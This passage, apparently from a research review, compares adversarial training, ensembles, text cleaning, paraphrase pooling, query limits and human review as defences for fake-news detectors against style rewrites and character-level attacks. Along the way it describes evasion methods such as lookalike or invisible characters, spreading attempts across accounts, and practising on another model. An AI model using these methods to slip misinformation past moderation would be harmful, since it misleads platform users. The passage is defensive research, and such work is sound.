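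The evidence for MANTIS is stronger on GossipCop. Its rate of 5.1% corresponds to about 63 overturned verdicts, compared with about 104 for SheepDog. Training on a randomly chosen rewrite lowered the union rate there only from 9.1% to 9.0%, so the improvement came from choosing the hardest version of each article. On PolitiFact, MANTIS's advantage over AdSent is less than one article. The study also lists only training and test sets and doesn't explain how its developers chose $\lambda$ or the number of training passes. If they used the test articles for this, the scores are somewhat too high.

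MANTIS-Bench can also miss false alarms in which a detector flags real articles because their tone is neutral. Its emotion test neutralises only the fake articles, so a detector that flagged every neutral article would score well. SheepDog flagged 93% of neutral real articles on GossipCop in the sentiment study, yet it scores a respectable 76.2 on this part of MANTIS-Bench. Developers who train on rewrites should also test on real articles in neutral, machine-written prose, since honest publishers edit with language models too.

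### Accuracy on unaltered text, and cost

The published results show little sign that adversarial training makes a detector worse on ordinary articles. Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on unaltered PolitiFact and GossipCop articles and raised macro-F1 on LUN from 82.1 to 93.0. AdStyle raised the AUC on unaltered PolitiFact articles from 0.936 to 0.946. In the MANTIS study's run, however, SheepDog scored two points lower than RoBERTa on PolitiFact, a difference of about two articles.

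However, the original articles have to stay in the training data. When MANTIS trained only on the hardest rewrites, macro-F1 on unaltered articles fell from 93.5 to 89.3 on PolitiFact and from 78.6 to 75.2 on GossipCop.

AdSent has the highest reported accuracy on unaltered GossipCop articles, 79.4% against 78.6% for MANTIS, but this small lead is best ignored. Its accuracy and macro-F1 there are identical, to two decimal places, to the figures that Tahmasebi and colleagues published for neutralised articles. The *MANTIS* study describes its AdSent results as a fresh reproduction, which would be unlikely to match those figures so exactly.

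The methods differ greatly in how many rewrites they need. For GossipCop, with some 6,300 training articles, the numbers are roughly these:

| Method | Rewrites for training | Extra work for each article checked |
|---|---:|---|
| SheepDog | 13,000 | None |
| AdStyle | 190,000, plus 9,000 to try out prompts | None |
| AdSent | 6,300 | One rewrite |
| MANTIS | 38,000 | None |

AdStyle's total comes from applying three prompts to every article in each of ten rounds. MANTIS uses fewer rewrites but runs the detector on all six versions at every training step.

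AdSent needs the least training by this count, but it takes a lot of computation to use because a language model has to rewrite every article. On the same Chinese test set, it used 14.0 GPU-hours and about twice as much memory as MANTIS, which took 0.17 GPU-hours. The 84-fold difference in time would probably make AdSent impractical for a platform that checks millions of posts a day. The platform could run it only on posts that a faster detector classifies with low confidence, but a successful style attack makes the detector classify a post wrongly with high confidence, so some of the posts that most need the second check wouldn't get it.

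### Unseen rewriters, styles and topics

The main objection to these results is that the tests resemble the training. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks for SheepDog and AdStyle, and GPT-5-mini wrote both for MANTIS on the English datasets. A detector might learn to handle one model's phrasing and still depend on style as much as before.

Training on rewritten examples still seems to help when a different model does the rewriting. When Gemini-Pro wrote the attacks on PolitiFact, the average AUC was 0.831 for the plain detector, 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.912 for AdStyle. AdStyle beat the plain detector by 0.081, close to its 0.085 lead with GPT-3.5, though its lead over SheepDog shrank. Wu and colleagues instead changed the model that generated SheepDog's training material, using LLaMA2. SheepDog's score on LUN fell from 85.6 to 81.9, still far above plain RoBERTa's, and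 its scores on the other two datasets hardly changed.

Rewrites in new styles are harder to handle. On its own benchmark's style rewrites of PolitiFact, MANTIS lost 2.8 points of macro-F1 and RoBERTa lost 8.3. On the SheepDog study's CNN and National Enquirer rewrites, which MANTIS had not trained on, it lost 11.6 points and plain RoBERTa lost 11.2. Training on six kinds of rewrite therefore gave no visible protection against the drop on that set, although MANTIS started and finished higher. With The Sun in place of the National Enquirer, MANTIS lost only 4.9 points and RoBERTa lost 9.1. Both results rest on 90 articles, but they suggest that robustness carries over to some new styles much better than to others.

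A change of topic or language can lower a classifier's score more than a change of style. SheepDog scored 66.3 on unaltered LUN articles when trained on PolitiFact, compared with 93.0 when trained on LUN itself. MANTIS, trained on English celebrity news, scored 61.1 on Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social-media news. The same LLaMA model without fine-tuning scored 66.3 there, so the English training had lowered its score on unaltered Chinese text. On the rewritten Chinese articles, the model without fine-tuning dropped to between 33 and 43, while MANTIS stayed between 57 and 61. The training had made MANTIS less sensitive to presentation, even in another language, but it wasn't very good at recognising fake Chinese news.

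### Attackers who adapt to the hardened detector

All the tests so far use attacks that aren't adapted to the detector's new training. A real attacker whose rewrites stopped working would try something else. Wei and colleagues say that one of the field's open challenges is to move from fixed accuracy tests to evaluation under attack budgets.

Park and colleagues partly answer this with four further attacks on PolitiFact. In one, a language model judges an article, names the stylistic reason for its verdict and rewrites the article to avoid detection. AdStyle's AUC against this attack was 0.946, but the attack used feedback from the language model's own verdict rather than AdStyle's, and it was weak, since the plain detector still reached 0.888. A paraphrasing model trained to fool a detector was more effective, lowering the plain detector's AUC to 0.831 and AdStyle's to 0.921. Park and colleagues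 don't report training a new paraphraser against the finished AdStyle detector, as an adaptive attacker would.

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a detector against each other over five rounds. In each round, a small language model rewrites 500 real articles, and the detector learns from the results. The attacker then receives the detector's confidence, the five words that influenced it most and written advice on what to change. The rewrites change the facts, for instance by swapping names or reversing outcomes, so the detector learns to notice altered facts with the help of retrieved news articles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about detecting claims that are reworded but otherwise unchanged.

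The best adaptive test available comes from the InCrediblAE competition. To harden the surprise classifier, Przybyła and colleagues trained RoBERTa for one pass over the training data, attacked that data with BERT-ATTACK, and then trained the model for one more pass on the original texts plus the successful attacks. The teams had a week to query this classifier and adjust their methods. The table shows the share of verdicts they changed for this classifier and for an ordinary BERT. The figures cover both acceptable and misleading texts.

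| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TurQUaz | OpenFact | TextTrojaners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda | 70% → 32% | 68% → 26% | 97% → 93% | 99% → 97% |
| Fact checking | 77% → 79% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Rumours | 44% → 41% | 38% → 28% | 78% → 71% | 80% → 87% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% → 67% | 84% → 47% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| COVID-19 tweets | 74% → 68% | 96% → 75% | 91% → 99% | 98% → 100% |

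The hardened classifier resisted BERT-ATTACK much better on propaganda and hyperpartisan news, and it also better resisted TurQUaz's character edits, which it had not been trained on, but it did no better against either attack on fact checking. The two strongest attacks succeeded almost as often as before, or more often. The organisers did not run an ordinary RoBERTa for comparison, so the differences in the table may come partly from the change of model.

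Hardening did increase the number of queries some attacks needed. TextTrojaners' average rose from 4,097 to 10,287 per propaganda sentence and from 2,629 to 6,491 per COVID-19 tweet, though it fell from 1,391 to 499 on fact checking. Even 499 queries is far more than most platforms would allow, so a modest query limit would have stopped this attack with or without hardening.

Many of the successful rewrites also failed to keep the original meaning, so they don't count as evasions here. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) analysed their own entry, the TextTrojaners attack. Of the fact-checking rewrites that annotators judged, 63% had changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. SINAI's attack, which swapped in lookalike characters and kept the meaning in 99% of cases, succeeded 97% of the time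 against BERT but only 50% of the time against the hardened RoBERTa. The hardened classifier may therefore be considerably better against attacks that leave the claim readable than the strongest entries suggest, although the drop could be due to the change of model rather than the hardening.

None of this tests style rewriting against SheepDog, AdStyle, AdSent or MANTIS. A developer could run that test now, for instance with TREPAT. AdStyle's own search would also work as an attack if it were changed to lower the scores of fake articles instead of bringing the AUC close to 0.5. The developer would train the same model with and without rewrites, run a new attack on each version with the same query budget, and have people check the successful rewrites. If the two evasion rates were similar, the training would have taught the detector little beyond the rewrites it was trained on.

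## Combining detectors and other defences in use

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. A platform can also keep its detectors unchanged and combine several of them, clean or rewrite each text before classifying it, limit how often an author may try to get a text past them, or pass difficult cases to people.

### What a second detector can add

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several detectors into one decision. With voting, it flags a text if more than half of the detectors do. With averaging, it compares their mean score with a threshold, sometimes giving the better detectors more weight. Under the any-flag rule, it flags a text if at least one detector does.

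Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are misleading. One detector catches 60% of them and another catches 90%, and each wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable posts. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of the misleading posts. The any-flag rule, which flags a post if either detector does, therefore has a recall of 0.96 and a false-alarm rate of $1-0.98^2$, or 3.96%.

| Rule | Misleading posts caught | False alarms |
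|---|---:|---:|
| Better detector alone | 9,000 | 19,800 |
| Either flags, errors independent | 9,600 | 39,204 |
| Either flags, weaker detector also misses all that the better one misses | 9,000 | 19,800 to 39,600 |
| Both must flag, errors independent | 5,400 | 396 |

In the independent case, the second detector finds 600 more misleading posts and adds 19,404 false alarms, or about 32 for each extra catch. If the weaker detector also misses everything that the better one misses, it adds no catches at all. For cases in between, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of misleading posts that the two detectors miss and $\varphi$ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

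$$m_{12}=m_1m_2+\varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Here a correlation of 0.2 lowers the combined recall from 0.96 to 0.93, and at 0.41, the highest possible correlation, recall is back to 0.90. Some correlation is likely, because detectors trained on the same articles learn many of the same cues, and a rewrite that removes a shared cue affects every detector that relies on it.

A fair test also has to compare the ensemble with the better detector at the same false-alarm rate. If the platform lowered that detector's threshold until it wrongly flagged 3.96% of acceptable posts, as the ensemble does, it could catch more misleading posts on its own, so the ensemble is worth using only if it still catches more.

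Majority voting produces fewer false alarms but can lower recall further when an attack succeeds. Three independent detectors that each catch 60% of misleading texts catch 65% by majority vote, but if rewriting lowers each one's recall to 40%, the vote catches only 35%. When scores are averaged instead, a detector that is confidently wrong, as zero-shot models often are after a style attack, can outweigh one that is right. For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.02 average 0.46, so the text passes.

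### The evidence on ensembles

Few published studies have tested ensembles against rewrites of misinformation that preserve the claim, and none seem to have done so for clickbait. Mehdiyev recommends pairing a word-count model (the support vector machine) with a fine-tuned encoder (DeBERTa) and expects the pair to be more robust than either model alone, but did not test it.

The published scores give a range for how well the any-flag rule would work. Assuming no false alarms, the support vector machine caught about 88% of GPT-4o's rewrites, 91% of Gemini's and 95% of Claude's, and DeBERTa caught 81%, 76% and 58%. Flagging an article when either detector does would catch about 98% of each set if their misses were independent. If DeBERTa missed every rewrite that the support vector machine missed, the pair would catch no more than the support vector machine alone, and DeBERTa's extra false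 alarms could lower F1 on GPT-4o's rewrites from 0.936 to about 0.92. Counting the articles that both detectors missed would show how many the pair catches. This should take little computing time, since all of Mehdiyev's experiments together took less than two hours on one GPU.

Das and Dodge tested one kind of ensemble, the random forest, on paraphrased COVID-19 items. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and they also tested single trees. With TF-IDF features, the forest's F1 fell from 0.899 to 0.885 on GPT's paraphrases, 0.871 on Llama's and 0.851 on Pegasus's. The single tree's fell from 0.846 to 0.806, 0.785 and 0.786. The forest's F1 fell less than the tree's in all nine combinations of features and paraphraser. But logistic regression, a single model, lost about as little as the forest, so voting may only have made up for the instability of single trees. It is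 also unclear whether Das and Dodge retrained their detectors on the paraphrases.

Results from Sultana and colleagues indicate how far detectors' misses can overlap. They tested rewrites of false political statements that had evaded GPT-4o on a second model, a public zero-shot classifier that had caught all the original fake news. The attack had never queried this classifier, yet 72% of the rewrites evaded it too. Since the attack had succeeded against GPT-4o on 65% of the statements, about 47% of the statements would have got past both models under the any-flag rule. All of the rewrites that had evaded Llama-3-70B also evaded the classifier. Some of the overlap may not be error, because it is correct for both models to pass a rewrite that has turned the claim into fiction.

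Many other ensembles have results only on unaltered text. *Enhancing Fake News Detection via PSO-Optimized Ensemble Learning* (2025) averages the scores of a support vector machine, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and a random forest. All three use the same TF-IDF values, and the articles come from ISOT, where Mehdiyev's support vector machine alone reached an F1 of 0.996. *Weighted Ensemble Model for Tackling Fake News* trains eight classifiers on the same numerical representations of the articles, produced by BERT. Classifiers that share an input probably miss many of the same misleading articles. Chawla and colleagues tested ClickGuard, which adds counted features to BERT, on altered headlines, but they made only small edits.

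In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky tested detectors of AI-generated text and found that the ensembles that performed best before paraphrasing also lost the most performance after it. All of these ensembles included Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models.

Combining text with other kinds of information looks more promising. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared classifiers that use tweet text, account behaviour or both. When the researchers changed the links, hashtags, mentions and capitals in bots' tweets to match human habits, F1 fell from 0.733 to 0.644 for the text classifier but only from 0.932 to 0.927 for the combined one. The behavioural classifier stayed at 0.916 because it doesn't use the text. This test measured bot detection,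 though, and account behaviour may not reveal a false story posted by an established human account. Evidence can also help. In *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025), a system that checks claims with several tools lost 9.5 points of accuracy when a language model rewrote the text, while GPT-4o alone lost 19.4.

An attacker who can see the output of an ensemble of detectors can treat it as a single detector and keep rewriting the text until no detector in it flags the text. Account history takes longer to fake than text, but Wei and colleagues describe research on attackers who alter account attributes, comments and sharing patterns.

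### Cleaning the text first

Some attacks insert invisible characters or replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested how well a platform can undo such edits, using nine detectors of AI-generated text. The program deletes invisible characters, maps 47 lookalikes back to ordinary letters and converts the rest to standard forms. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and all nine detectors performed normally again. On texts with lookalike letters, detection recovered to 86–104% of its normal level.

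Cleaning text also protects honest authors from being wrongly flagged. One detector was set to flag 1% of unaltered human-written texts. It flagged 98% of them after researchers inserted invisible characters, and 1% again after cleaning.

Cleaning text with a much larger official list of lookalike characters removed more of the substituted characters but did not restore detection, and it raised false alarms on unaltered human texts for four of the nine detectors. In misinformation, cleaning can also corrupt dates and figures. Some entries in the InCrediblAE competition wrote "1" for "l", and a program that reversed this everywhere would also change every genuine "1".

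Cleaning text takes very few resources, but an attacker can avoid it by changing words instead of characters. In Shill and Nandi's test, cleaning restored none of the texts in which synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words.

### Rewriting the text before classifying it

A platform could also use a language model to paraphrase each incoming text, to try to remove whatever the attacker had added. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) reports substantial gains from this approach against word and character edits, but it tested film reviews and news topics rather than misinformation or clickbait.

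Paraphrasing helped little in the only direct test on fake news. Sultana and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten political statements that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B and classified them again. This corrected between 0% and 10% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the version of the attack, or about seven of 240 rewrites in total. The result makes sense, because paraphrasing a soberly worded rewrite usually doesn't change its tone.

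Looking for signs of manipulation worked no better. A filter for unusual wording, set to flag 1% of ordinary texts, caught none of these rewrites. A language model asked to spot manipulated texts caught at most 4% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged 11% to 30% of ordinary statements.

Instead of replacing the text, a platform can classify several versions and pool the answers. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, do this in three steps:

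1. A language model with seven billion parameters sees 16 of the classifier's training examples, without labels, and rewrites the incoming text four times to resemble them.
2. The classifier judges the original and the four rewrites.
3. The system averages the five sets of probabilities or takes a vote.

Suppose a fake story in newswire style scores 0.30, and its rewrites score 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. The average is 0.54, so the system flags a story that the classifier alone would have passed. But averaging can also make the system miss a fake that the classifier alone would have flagged. If a sensational fake scores 0.95 and its four rewrites, which are more neutral, score 0.35 each, the average is only 0.47.

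O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, toxic comments and news topics. It raised BERT's accuracy on data unlike its training set by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The news test is closest to a style attack because it uses the same articles rewritten as social media posts. The change of style lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.4% to 88.6%, and pooling raised it to 89.7%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. On the original articles, pooling lowered accuracy by almost one percentage point.

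The toxicity result gives platforms another reason for caution. Accuracy rose by seven points, but only because fewer non-toxic comments were wrongly flagged, and a defence against evasion needs to catch more harmful text. With pooling, the average accuracy of Falcon, a larger language model used as the classifier, fell slightly. The prompt also allows the rewriter to "change the details of the text if necessary", which is harmless for judging sentiment but could turn a false claim into a true one.

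Each text needs four calls to a language model and five runs of the classifier, although the gains levelled off after two rewrites. Rewriting only the texts on which the classifier was uncertain cut the number of texts to rewrite by 58% on average and kept most of the gain on sentiment. This shortcut would be risky after a style attack, since the classifier may be confident in its wrong answer. An attacker could respond by generating similar rewrites privately and publishing only a text whose rewrites also look harmless.

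Related methods have had mixed results in detecting AI-generated text. When Shill and Nandi scored five paraphrases of each text instead of the original, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked ones. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) trained a model to recover the original wording of paraphrased texts, which raised AUC by an average of 22% across seven detectors. To work on news, such a model would have to restore the tabloid style of fake stories that had been rewritten in sober prose, without giving honest reports the same style. The 2024 system uses a separate detector to decide which texts to restore, and that detector could also be attacked.

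Removing stylistic cues by a fixed rule takes much less computation. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Kelk, Basseri and colleagues, 2022) kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives in claims and evidence before giving them to a fact-checking BERT. Macro-F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.340 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes and from 0.282 to 0.285 on PolitiFact claims. These scores are low for a task with three labels, and the researchers tested no attack. The rule also keeps loaded adjectives and can reverse a claim's meaning by deleting "not".

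### Fusing three styles

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, give the detector several versions of each text at once instead of pooling its verdicts on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites each video's title and description in neutral, formal and sensational styles. An encoder turns the original and the three rewrites into vectors, and the detector learns how much weight to give each, with a guaranteed minimum for the original. Training also pulls the vectors for versions of the same text closer together, so that tone matters less.

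Without the fusion of extra versions, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.5% on a Chinese dataset and from 85.0% to 80.9% on an English one. Tian and colleagues conclude that the fusion makes the detector more robust to style. However, both tests used ordinary videos, so they don't show that the extra versions protect against an attacker's rewrite. Three plain paraphrases might also have improved accuracy just as much.

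Every new video needs three more calls to a language model. The detector's published speed of about 680 videos a second doesn't include the time for these calls, because the researchers prepared the rewrites in advance. In principle, an attacker could produce the same three versions and look for wording that gets all of them past a similar detector. Rewriting the caption wouldn't change the images and sound, which would still have to fit the story.

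### Limiting attempts

Query limits work best against attacks that search for weak words. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, a limit of 50 queries stopped BERT-ATTACK from changing any of BERT's classifications of hyperpartisan news. Przybyła and colleagues therefore count the chance to make many queries, along with long texts, among the main risk factors.

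Limiting the number of attempts helps much less when each attempt is likely to succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, reducing the limit from 50 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one success from 92% to 40%. If each has a 40% chance, an attacker limited to three attempts still has a 78% chance of at least one success. The one-pass attacks on fake news detectors don't use the detector's answers, so a limit can't weaken them.

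An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts or practise on another model. The large overlap in Sultana and colleagues' results suggests that practising elsewhere can work well. A platform could count repeated attempts to publish the same rejected claim across all accounts, instead of limiting each account separately. It would then have to recognise reworded claims, and rewriting makes that harder too. The limit could also block honest authors who are trying to correct a wrongly flagged post.

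### Sending cases to people

Human reviewers can check a claim against evidence, but they can read only a small share of what a large platform publishes, so they usually receive the texts the detector is least certain about.

In the video study, Tian and colleagues tested this approach with a larger, slower detector in place of people. Sending it the hardest 25% of videos raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.9% on the Chinese dataset and from 85.0% to 89.5% on the English one, slightly better than the slower detector achieved on its own. The reported speed of 531 videos a second is doubtful, however. The slower detector handles about 30 English videos a second, so if it receives every fourth video, the whole system can process only about 121 a second unless it runs several copies of that detector.

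This worked because the detector's errors on ordinary videos were concentrated in the cases it was uncertain about. Reviewers would never see the confident errors that follow a style attack. Wei and colleagues call for better calibrated uncertainty and list auditable human review among the field's open challenges.

It may be better to send posts to human reviewers when two detectors disagree than when a single detector has low confidence. In the earlier example with independent errors, exactly one detector flags 4,200 misleading posts and 38,808 acceptable ones per million posts. If reviewers always judge these correctly and the platform acts automatically on posts that both detectors flag, recall is 0.96 with only 396 false alarms. But at two minutes per post, the 43,008 reviews take about 1,430 hours, or about 180 eight-hour days. An attacker could also try to overload the reviewers with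 borderline posts, or keep rewriting a post until neither detector flags it.

In this example, 400 misleading posts get past both detectors and never reach a reviewer. Random checks would rarely find them, because about 951,000 acceptable posts also passed, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no misleading ones. Reviewers could instead start with the most viewed posts. That would not raise recall by much, but it could limit how many people read a false story.
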